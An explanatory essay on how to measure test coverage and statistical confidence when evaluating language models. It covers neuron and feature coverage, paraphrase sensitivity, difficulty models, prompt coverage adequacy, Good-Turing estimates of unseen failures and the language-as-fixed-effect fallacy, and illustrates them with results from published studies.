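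They first asked whether coverage responds to errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In the noise copy, a small change such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same. In the adversarial copy, a similar change such as "medicwne" for "medicine" made the answer wrong.

Adding the adversarial copies raised coverage on most criteria, but so did adding the noise. For models of the GPT and LLaMA type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the adversarial copies and 21.6 with the noise. Across all 33 configurations (11 settings of the criteria on three types of model), the adversarial copies added only slightly more coverage than the noise. The difference is 0.32 per cent in the paper's summary, 0.28 per cent in its results section, and about 0.23 percentage points when calculated from its table.

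This limitation is less damaging than it sounds, because code coverage doesn't single out failing inputs either. Inputs of 37 and 80 metres run exactly the same lines of the controller. Still, a rise in neuron coverage mostly shows that testers have added new inputs, so it isn't a reliable sign that they have found faults.

The second question was whether coverage is higher for more varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made by slightly rewording a small sample of them, one with more rewordings than the other. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals and lowest for the set with fewer rewordings. The results matched this order in 26 of 33 configurations, compared with the five or six expected by chance. With translation and summarisation included, the total was 44 of 55. Most failures involved NLC and its variant NLC+, or low thresholds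 at which coverage was already close to 100 per cent.

For the third question, the researchers varied the balance of categories by comparing 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 30 of 33 configurations.

Finally, they used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by swapping synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When a variant raised coverage, the program kept it as a starting point for further changes.

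| Guidance | Variants that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from all three criteria as 4.56 per cent, but its introduction gives 3.35 per cent. The counts support the first figure, which is a difference in percentage points (20.45 minus 15.89). The guided search found 29 per cent more errors, a more useful gain than the paper's word "slightly" suggests. The 15 extra errors from plain neuron coverage could easily be due to chance.

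However, the comparison fixes the number of variants and ignores the time taken. Guiding the search by all three criteria took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation. An unguided search could have spent that time trying more variants, so Chen and colleagues recommend comparing criteria over equal time. The count also assumes that no change altered the right answer, although changing a sentence's tense can affect whether it follows from another.

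Ren and colleagues saw similar patterns in models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. But the models were small and old by current standards, and most of the tasks had a short list of possible answers, so the results may not carry over to a modern chatbot writing free text.

### Why an active neuron need not mean a tested behaviour

The toy network shows how full neuron coverage can miss a serious fault. Suppose it outputs "yes" whenever h₁ − h₂ − h₃ is greater than 0, and the tester adds the inputs (0.1, 0.9), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2). Every neuron now exceeds 0.5 on at least one test, and the network's output is correct on all five. But it outputs "no" for (0.9, 0.7), because h₁ is 0.2 and h₃ is 0.6. It makes the same mistake whenever a is larger than b and b is at least 0.5, which is true of an eighth of all possible inputs.

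The network's fault lies in how h₁ and h₃ combine. Counting pairs of neurons might not expose it, because the input (0.9, 0.2) already activates both at a threshold of 0 and the network answers correctly. The neuron h₄ has no effect on the answer, yet it makes up a quarter of the coverage score.

A programmer writes each line of code for a purpose, so an unexecuted line points to a situation the tests left out. Training doesn't assign purposes to neurons in this way. Pei and colleagues illustrated their idea with neurons for noses and wheels, but admitted in a footnote that people can't always match a neuron to a particular task. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or be one of many that together represent a single thing. If a neuron stays inactive throughout the tests, a search program may find an input that activates it, but people may not be able to tell what that input tests.

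### Features in place of neurons

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, look for units with clearer meanings. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People can label many of these features with a recognisable topic. If a feature labelled "medical warnings" stayed inactive during testing, a tester would know what to try next, much as they would with an unexecuted line of code.

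*RACC* (2026) argues that counting every neuron equally obscures safety-relevant activity, and proposes measuring coverage only over internal representations of safety-related concepts. *Less is Enough* (2026) applies feature coverage to generated data rather than to tests. It proves that its coverage measure is exact, but this follows directly from the definition, which counts a feature as covered when the data activate it. The proof does not establish that the feature corresponds to a behaviour users care about.

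Feature coverage can also become uninformative as it approaches 100 per cent. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that became active at least once as the number of prompts grew. For several autoencoders attached to a model's first layer, the share passed 99 per cent within about 16,000 prompts. It was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rarely or never active. These figures don't show whether prompts that activate new features reveal more errors. To find out, researchers could compare test sets of equal cost, some chosen for feature coverage and others at random, and count the distinct failures each reveals.

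The dictionary can have gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can't reliably recover a concept that is absent or very rare in its training activations. If those activations came from text with few hospital letters, the dictionary might have no feature for a warning about coughing up blood. A test set could then activate every feature without including such a warning, just as tests of the car controller could run every line without revealing that the programmer forgot about ice.

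## Coverage measured over prompts

Testers can also leave the inside of the model alone and ask how much of the space of possible prompts a test set covers. That space is enormous. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens per prompt, the number of possible prompts is about

(10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

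Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to try.

A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make a program hard to test, though. A program that counts the words in a one-megabyte file has 256^1,000,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400,000, yet a programmer can test it quite well with a few dozen files, such as an empty one, one with a single word, and one with double spaces. If the program handles a double space between "red" and "car", programmers see no need to test one between "blue" and "van".

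### What justifies an equivalence class

The programmer can put "red car" and "blue van" in one class because the program runs the same instructions for both. A shared path through the code doesn't alone guarantee the same test result. In the faulty car controller, 37 and 80 metres follow the same path, but only 80 passes. The speed on that path is always 20, so the tester can see that the shortest distance is the most dangerous. If 36 metres had passed, every longer distance would have too.

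Code paths and neuron activity do not reliably separate one behaviour of a language model from another, so testers have to group prompts into classes by how they look to people or by what they mean.

Sifakis's strict definition doesn't help in choosing them, because it refers to verdicts that the tester doesn't have yet. It also requires agreement on any pair of runs, so a prompt may not even be equivalent to itself. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that outputs can vary between runs even at temperature zero. They recommend judging a prompt by its outcomes over several runs. None of the six open-source testing tools they examined had an explicit way to do that.

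### How much rewording matters

Different wordings of one question are the most natural candidate for an equivalence class, and researchers have tested them heavily. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then used automatic checks to remove rewordings that changed the meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark.

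Average accuracy hardly moved. For the 13 models they tested, it usually changed by less than five percentage points. Individual results were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent with the original wordings and 16.9 per cent when the researchers took the majority result over all wordings. Yet the grade had changed on 23 per cent of the questions. The gains and losses had cancelled out. (The grades included "not attempted", so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.)

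Stronger models were more consistent. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results within 8 per cent of the sets of rewordings for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and within 21 per cent for TruthfulQA. Testing one wording per question may then be enough to support a claim about average accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that a model will answer a particular question correctly when someone else asks it in different words.

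*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models of modest size on several wordings of each problem. The worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model got every wording right, and the best-case score counts it if the model got any wording right. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 percentage points. On a benchmark of school mathematics, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent with the original wordings, 38.2 per cent in the worst case and 99.2 per cent in the best.

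Much of that gap follows from the number of attempts. A model with a 93.4 per cent chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, will get 14 wordings in a row right only 38 per cent of the time, since 0.934^14 = 0.38. Grading errors add up in the same way, and Thakur and colleagues used a model judge whose grades they hadn't compared with human ones. Using different judges and different models to reword the prompts lowered the average rate at which correct answers broke from 46 to about 35 per cent, but the models' ranking by fragility barely changed.

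In the same study, the models lost 49 per cent of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 12 per cent when white space was added. The most damaging changes were largely the same across models. About two-thirds of the problems had at least one wording that changed the result. A single random rewording exposed only 30 per cent of these unstable problems, while ten exposed 93 per cent. An unchanged result after one paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that a model's performance on a question is stable.

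### The reply that scoring is to blame

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that crude scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, or search its response for an answer in a fixed format, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. On a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates with crude scoring. When a language model judged the answers, accuracy averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

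*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports part of this argument. It scores each option in a multiple-choice question by its best paraphrase, which narrowed the gap between models' English and Spanish results.

However, Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 300 of the questions under all 12 templates. Only 73 per cent of the questions received the same verdict every time, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 52 per cent. They present this as high agreement, which it is for average scores, but more than a quarter of the supposed equivalence classes still had members with different verdicts, even with careful grading. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when a model grades the answers, rewording its instructions could also change which model came out best, mostly on factual questions, where one would expect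 the judge to have least trouble.

Using instructions that a program can check avoids the dispute about judges. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements such as a word limit. It added nine variants of each prompt: three rewordings, three with an extra instruction that the checking program ignored, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt in 78.4 per cent of cases.

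If each family were a true equivalence class, the second figure would also be 95.9 per cent. If all the prompts were equally hard and passing one had no bearing on passing the others, it would be 0.959^10, or about 66 per cent. The actual figure lies between the two, so passing one member of a family makes the model more likely to pass the rest but doesn't come close to guaranteeing it.

Even a very small change to a prompt can make a model fail a test. Dong and colleagues saw many test cases fail with Qwen3-8B after they changed "at most 600" words to "at most 610", though any sensible tester would have put those two prompts in the same class.

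There is less evidence about newer models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. Each family gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs, but ten pairs are too few to tell a 1 per cent rate of change from a 20 per cent one. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, reports broadly stable failure rates after rewording, such as 36 and 34 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But those rates are averages, and the results from Faghih and colleagues show that averages can obscure large differences.

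### Why passing hard cases doesn't cover the easy ones

Testers would save a lot of work if they could try only the hardest prompts, as Li and colleagues did with driving situations. This works on the controller's top path because the property itself ranks the distances by danger. For prompts, somebody has to choose the ranking, and the model's behavior may not match it.

On average, models do worse on harder tasks. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning problems in Bengali, GPT-6 Luna produced correct plans for 96 per cent of the easy problems and 69 per cent of the hard ones. The saving requires a much stronger rule, that a model that solves a hard problem also solves every easier one. GPT-6 Luna's results violate this rule, because it failed some easy problems while solving most of the hard ones. The average decline can also be small. In *EngTrace* (2025), every model scored lower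 on advanced engineering problems than on easy ones, but by as little as 0.6 percentage points, and under the researchers' preferred test the difference was statistically clear for only one model.

How hard people find a question is at best a rough guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models solving spelling puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time, although over 80 per cent of human players found them. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied several older model families on a range of tasks. Questions that were easy for people were usually easier for the models too, but the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. Newer models had improved mainly on the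 hard questions.

Asking the model to rate the difficulty doesn't solve the problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest had little to do with how often they succeeded.

Sometimes the trend reverses. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 4.5 per cent of low-difficulty questions in Swahili but 35.7 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. On the medium-difficulty questions it had almost entirely stopped reasoning in Swahili, and the paper suggests that it did better because it had switched to a language it handles well.

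Psychologists who design exams have a standard model of difficulty called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance p that model m answers question i correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m + β_i

where θ_m is the model's overall ability and β_i is how easy the question is. This formula gives every model the same ranking of questions from easy to hard. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well a particular question suits a particular model, because language models also differ systematically in which questions favour them. Weak models can be especially irregular. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found some that scored poorly on a medical topic overall but answered several questions that fewer than a fifth of models got right. Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Either way, a correct answer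 to a very hard question was poor evidence about the rest of the topic.

Even if the formula were exactly right, a model would only be more likely to succeed on easier questions, not certain to. A tester who wants to rule out failures on easy prompts still has to try easy prompts.

### Lists of topics and combinations of features

The simplest measure of coverage over prompts is a checklist. A tester takes a list of school subjects or occupations, writes prompts for the entries, and reports the share of entries with at least one prompt. Even full coverage doesn't show that any entry was tested thoroughly, because one question about a shift rota is enough to cover "nurse".

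A checklist helps testers find subjects they have neglected. If a test set for a hospital chatbot contains nothing about children, the tester will see the gap and can fill it. But there is less reason to think a complete checklist predicts how many failures remain. SORRY-Bench, for example, matched the broad subjects of the system cards but left many of their testable claims untested. GPT-5 did very well across IFEval's 25 types of requirement, but Dong and colleagues exposed many more failures by adding related prompts to the same types.

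Checklists work better when a system's builders have declared what it can do. In *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi and Micucci (2026) describe chatbots that companies build for tasks such as booking appointments. The developer lists the "intents" the bot can recognise, such as making an appointment, and the paths a conversation can take between them. A tester can then count the intents and paths that the tests have exercised, much as a programmer counts lines of code. The study is a plan and has no results yet, but Clerissi and Micucci note that existing tools mostly test single exchanges and miss longer conversations. Users can also word a single intent in endless ways, and someone who asks for "a slot Monday-ish" might not get the appointment they would have got by asking for "next Monday".

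Testers can also describe each prompt by several features at once. Suppose the hospital chooses six features of a letter and its request, such as the department, the reader's age and the length of the summary, and allows five values for each, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. Testing them all might be too expensive, but 25 well-chosen prompts are enough to include every pair of values from different features. Covering every pair would catch a failure that occurs whenever, say, a heart letter goes to a child, but it could easily miss one that occurs only when the summary must also be very short.

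This method assumes that failures depend on only one or two features and that the tester has named the right ones. Both assumptions are uncertain for language. The number of pairs can also grow quickly. The values in the study by Zhang and colleagues form about 5.5 million pairs. Their random draws covered less than 3 per cent of these, so they couldn't show that the untried pairs were harmless.

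### Distance between prompts

Instead of naming features, a tester can measure the distance between prompts in an embedding, where similar texts tend to lie close together. One way to define coverage is then

coverage_r(T) = share of prompts in the target population that lie within distance r of some prompt in T

The target population is the full set of prompts, with their frequencies, that the test is meant to represent. In practice, the tester uses a large sample of real prompts instead. Full coverage means that every prompt in the sample has a close neighbour in the test set. Measuring coverage this way helps the tester avoid wasting tests on near-duplicates and notice clusters of real prompts that nobody thought to test.

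The rewording studies suggest that r is hard to choose, because it has to be small enough that neighbours usually pass or fail together. Rewordings of one question are about as close in meaning as two different prompts can be. For GPT-4.1 on MATH-500, only 8 per cent of the sets of rewordings contained a conflict, so a neighbour's result was a fairly good guide. For Qwen 3 4B on TruthfulQA, nearly half of the sets contained one. A distance that works for one model and task may therefore not work for another, and a tester has to run neighbouring prompts to find out.

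Distance in an embedding may also not match the differences that matter for testing. Two letters that differ only in the word "not" could have similar embeddings, though their correct summaries are opposites. As with feature coverage, a higher score doesn't by itself show that a test set finds more distinct failures than a random one.

### Ability demands

Another approach sorts prompts by the abilities they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in which a language model rates each question on 18 scales, using a written rubric for each. The scales measure things such as how much reasoning a question requires, or how much knowledge of a particular field. A question about the capital of France requires little of either, while a proof in advanced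 mathematics requires a lot of both.

The ratings give each question a profile of demands. The researchers compared these profiles with the results to profile each model's abilities, based on the demand level at which its chance of success falls to about half. This addresses part of the problem about difficulty, because a question can be easy on one scale and hard on another. For example, "data" may be a familiar word to people but still be hard for a model to find in a puzzle.

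Testers cannot cover every profile. If each scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, there are 6^18 profiles, or about 100 trillion, although many of them could never occur. A tester could more realistically aim to cover each level of each scale, which gives 108 cases, or each pair of levels on two different scales, which gives 5,508. Even checking the 108 single levels would show whether a benchmark presented as a test of reasoning contains any questions that require much of it.

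ADeLe has better evidence than the other measures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 models on 63 tasks and found that the demand ratings were better than embeddings at predicting which questions a model would answer correctly, especially on unfamiliar tasks. But the prediction is a probability, and two wordings with identical demands can still receive different verdicts. Predicting individual answers well also doesn't show that a test set with full coverage of the scales will find more kinds of failure than a random one.

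### Prompt Coverage Adequacy

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for testing programs that a language model writes from a prompt. It estimates how many of the requirements in that one prompt a set of tests has exercised. Thet​est cases are inputs to the generated program, and the prompt serves as its specification, so the measure doesn't capture coverage of the space of prompts.

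In their example, a prompt asks for a function that takes two whole numbers n and m. Its requirements are:

1. Average the whole numbers from n to m.
2. Round the result and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

Suppose the generated program omits the third requirement. Tests with n = 1, m = 5 and with n = 7, m = 13 run every line, and both pass. Only a test such as n = 7, m = 5 reveals the missing check. As with the controller whose programmer forgot about ice, nothing in the code shows that a case is missing, but here the prompt contains a sentence about it.

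The measure detects whether a test exercises a requirement by a change in a language model's surprise, or entropy. If a model assigns probability P to a piece of text, its surprise is −log P, so less probable text is more surprising. The method first splits the prompt into requirements R₁, R₂ and so on. It then computes the model's surprise at a test T twice, once with the prompt as it stands and once while artificially increasing the attention that the model pays to one requirement. The test covers requirement R_i if

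H(T | prompt with extra attention to R_i) − H(T | prompt) < τ

where H is the surprise and the threshold τ is zero or slightly negative. The idea is that a reader who is looking at the sentence about returning −1 will find a test of that case less surprising. In practice, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the prompt and measure its surprise at the answer "yes". If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, the surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.22 (using natural logarithms). With τ = −0.1, the test then covers the requirement. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

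To check whether the score helps find faults, Tambon and colleagues took faulty programs for 88 tasks from the HumanEval+ benchmark and 68 from LiveCodeBench, all with faults that the existing tests had missed. They then had a small language model write more tests. In one condition the researchers gave it the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other they gave it the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one. It detects the fault if it also expects the right output, so that the correct program passes and the faulty one fails.

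| Benchmark | Guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Code coverage | 61.4% | 18.2% |
| HumanEval+ | Prompt coverage | 92.0% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Code coverage | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Prompt coverage | 76.5% | 57.4% |

Prompt coverage did much better on both benchmarks. Some of its advantage in detection probably comes from better expected outputs rather than better inputs. On HumanEval+, the code-coverage tests detected fewer than a third of the faults they triggered, while the prompt-coverage tests detected about half. A model that reads a faulty program can easily treat the program's behaviour as correct. The experiment also never gave the model the prompt without any marks, so it's hard to tell how much the coverage measure added beyond reading the requirements.

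Across the two benchmarks, prompt coverage found 59 faults that the other method missed, and missed 9 that the other method found. In a separate analysis with sets of three tests, raising prompt coverage from 0 to 100 per cent increased the chance of detecting a fault by 7 to 39 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the model that computed the score. The benefit shrank as the number of tests grew.

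The measure depends on requirements that somebody has written down. It could help test a program that schedules hospital scans, if the prompt lists the rules. It would be much less useful for "Summarise this for Mum, she's worried", because most of the important requirements are unstated. A perfect score for one prompt also provides no evidence about whether the model will write a correct program for another.

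### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

All of these measures need a map of the prompts, such as a list, a space or a set of scales. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, needs no such map to estimate how much a test has missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded, and testers can apply it by treating types of failure as species.

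Suppose the hospital draws 1,000 prompts at random from those its patients and their families send, and a grader sorts the failures into types, such as a wrong month or a missing phone number. Sixty responses fail. Some types turn up repeatedly, but 12 types appear exactly once. If f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of prompts, the Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next prompt shows a new type of failure ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

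This works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary, so any of the 1,000 prompts could have come last. Twelve of them showed a type of failure that none of the other 999 did, and each of those 12 would have revealed a new type if it had come last. The next prompt should therefore reveal a new type with a probability of about 12 in 1,000. The overall failure rate is about 6 per cent, so the estimate is 4.8 per cent for types the hospital has already seen and 1.2 per cent for types it hasn't.

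The calculation assumes that the hospital draws the prompts independently from the target population, and that the next prompt comes from the same population. It also assumes that the model stays the same and that each response shows at most one type of failure. Expert-written benchmarks don't meet the first condition, however varied their questions, and neither do prompts chosen to provoke failures. If the hospital opens the chatbot to a new group of patients, the 1.2 per cent no longer applies.

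The estimate is rough, because another 1,000 prompts could plausibly have produced 6 or 18 single sightings. It also does not indicate how serious the unseen failures are. A new type of failure might be an odd greeting or a missing warning about coughing up blood.

The estimate also depends on how finely the grader sorts. If she counts every wrong date, name and phone number as one type called "factual slip", several of the 12 single sightings may merge and the estimate will fall, even though the responses haven't changed. The hospital therefore has to settle its list of types, or at least the rules for adding to it, before anyone looks at the results.

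## Sampling prompts and statistical significance

The hospital could estimate its unseen failures because it had drawn 1,000 prompts at random from the messages that patients and their families really sent. Random draws also justify the margin of error that testers attach to a score. If a model passes a share q of n test cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its pass rate is

q ± 1.96 · √(q(1 − q) / n)

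The chatbot passed 940 of the 1,000 prompts, so its 95 per cent interval is 94 ± 1.5 per cent. *Statistical inferences*, a guide for linguists, explains what "95 per cent" means. If the hospital drew many fresh random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the pass rate for all the messages. Statistical theory guarantees this only for random samples from the population in question.

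Suppose instead that a nurse writes the 1,000 prompts herself, and the chatbot again passes 940. The formula still gives 94% ± 1.5 percentage points, but nobody has said which larger set of prompts this estimate describes, or why her prompts should be representative of it.

### How benchmark authors choose questions

Most benchmark authors do not sample their questions at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17 per cent used any random sampling, and 7 per cent relied on it alone. In 43 per cent, the benchmark's authors wrote at least some of the questions by hand. Almost as many benchmarks reused data from older ones, and 31 per cent included questions generated by language models.

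Hand-picked questions can misrepresent a task in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

Just 16 per cent of the benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Adding a margin of error to the rest would be easy, but readers would still need to know which population it refers to.

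### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem with words. Coleman described it in 1964, and Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used.

Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One researcher picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random, tests hundreds of people on them, and finds that they spell the nouns better. A second researcher does the same with 20 other nouns and 20 other verbs and finds the opposite. Both results are statistically significant and would probably hold up if the researchers tested new people on the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

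The choice of words alone can easily produce such a result. If words of each kind vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gap between the two averages will vary from one choice of 40 words to the next with a standard deviation of

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 3.2 points

Testing more people doesn't reduce this figure. It makes the researcher more certain of a difference that exists only between those 20 nouns and those 20 verbs.

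A fixed effect is constant across the population of interest, and a random effect varies from one member to another. Both researchers treated people as a random sample but treated the words they tested as fixed, as if any other 20 nouns would have given the same answer. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that two common tests, one allowing for variation among people and the other among words, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

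With a language model, repeated runs take the place of the people, and questions and their wordings take the place of the words.

### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

Ball and colleagues demonstrated the fallacy on GPT-4, which has long been superseded. A program made lists by choosing "mango" or "peach" at random for each position, and GPT-4 had to count the mangoes. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect how accurately a model counts. They put the list before the question instead of after it, replaced the fruit names with "airedale" and "aspidistra", or made 70 per cent of the items mangoes instead of half. Each figure below comes from 500 trials.

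| Condition | 10 items | 20 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first, mango and peach | 89.0% | 48.2% | 12.6% |
| List first, mango and peach | 96.6% | 76.2% | 21.0% |
| Question first, airedale and aspidistra | 91.2% | 29.6% | 7.6% |
| Question first, 70 per cent mangoes | 70.2% | 30.8% | 17.6% |

For lists of 20, the formula gives a margin of 4.4 points around the 48.2 per cent. Moving the list to the front raised accuracy by 28 points.

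The program drew with equal probability from all 2^20 possible lists of 20 mangoes and peaches, a little over a million. The interval is therefore correct for one wording, one pair of words and one mix of items, but it is much too narrow for a claim about how well GPT-4 counts lists of 20 things. Ball and colleagues point out that when other sources of variation exist, the formula gives only a lower bound on the margin of error.

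A constant correction wouldn't fix the problem either, because adding mangoes made GPT-4 less accurate on lists of 10 and more accurate on lists of 40. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and estimating how much accuracy varies among them. This would treat wording as a random effect, but someone would still have to decide which wordings belong to the population.

The study has limits. Counting may be unusually hard for language models, and the researchers did not prompt GPT-4 to reason step by step. They also picked the four conditions themselves, so the size of the differences isn't an estimate of how much a typical change matters.

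### How later models do

Newer models count far better but still fail in some strange ways. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models, most from 2024, to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 common words. Accuracy ranged from about 30 to 89 per cent. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time with 10 items but only 5 per cent of the time with 11, because it tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. A test that used only 10-item lists would have given it a perfect score.

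In *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the larger models counted lists of up to 20 items almost without error, but Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27 per cent of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters. Step-by-step reasoning helps in some settings. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), it raised accuracy at counting items scattered through a passage by 28 to 63 percentage points, though accuracy still fell when many items were spread over a long text.

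In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models on a harder version, counting long rows of identical symbols. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count, at a median of 50 symbols. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 with a few mistakes, and the best result was 627. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) separated them.

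Dai and Fan's results also give a reason not to overstate the fallacy. They tried 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the counting limit, and the choice of symbols for only 6 per cent. The models mostly stayed in the same order across formats, so a test with one format could rank very different models fairly well, even though its figure for any one model depended heavily on the format. Among six models of similar ability, the format affected the limit almost as much as the choice of model did.

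On some tasks, instructions hardly matter. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from a law-school admission test was equivalent, to within two points, whether the models were given no special prompt, a prompt to act as an expert, or a fixed answer format. Testers can treat a detail as fixed only after they have varied it and found that it makes little difference.

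### The dispute over corpora

Linguists use collections of texts, called corpora, to study things like how often English speakers choose the passive voice. They have argued for years about whether any corpus is a random sample of a language.

Kilgarriff (2005) objected to significance tests because people never choose words at random. The null hypothesis is that two things are unrelated, which is practically never true in language, so almost any difference will be significant if the corpus is large enough. If 50.5 per cent of 300,000 sentences in one corpus have some feature, and 50.0 per cent of 300,000 in another, the difference is highly significant but probably of no interest. Linguists usually want to know whether there is a reason for a pattern, and a significant result only shows that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

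Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argues that Kilgarriff criticized significance tests for the wrong reason, that speakers don't choose their words at random. He says the tests instead require researchers to choose their texts at random, which they can't do for a whole language.

In *How Random is a Corpus?*, his main opponent, Evert (2006), imagines a library that contains everything speakers of a language have ever produced. Compiling a corpus is then like taking books from the shelves at random, so the randomness comes from the selection and not from the writing. Evert accepts that real corpora fall short of this, partly because linguists count words or sentences but collect whole texts, and sentences in the same text resemble each other.

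Koplenig shows the library's flaws by taking it literally. It would need to hold shopping lists, love letters, blackmail notes, and conversations among people who would talk differently if they knew they were being recorded. Its builders would also have to decide whether a bestseller goes in once or once per copy. He quotes the statisticians Berk and Freedman, who warn that imaginary populations are "seductive" because they seem to free researchers from having to understand how their data arose.

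The proportions matter as much as the contents. The British National Corpus is about 10 per cent speech and 90 per cent writing. Passives occur 12.1 times per 1,000 words in the written part and 4.2 times in the spoken part, which gives about 11 per 1,000 overall. Evert suspects that people really produce speech and writing in roughly the opposite proportions. In that case the estimate becomes

0.1 × 12.1 + 0.9 × 4.2 ≈ 5 per 1,000

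Collecting more text in the same proportions would not help to choose between 11 and 5. These proportions are test-case weights, and a benchmark that is half mathematics and half history has them too, even if its designers never considered them.

*Statistical inferences* offers a more moderate defence. A valid inference needs a sample without relevant bias. Random selection is the safest way to get one, but researchers can also argue from what they know about how the data were collected. If the sample clearly differs from the target population, they should describe the "sampled population" it represents and limit their conclusions to that. For some corpora, the sampled population is fairly easy to describe. According to Lancaster University's *Corpus Representativeness*, the compilers of one British corpus chose from publications listed in a national bibliography and a guide to the press.

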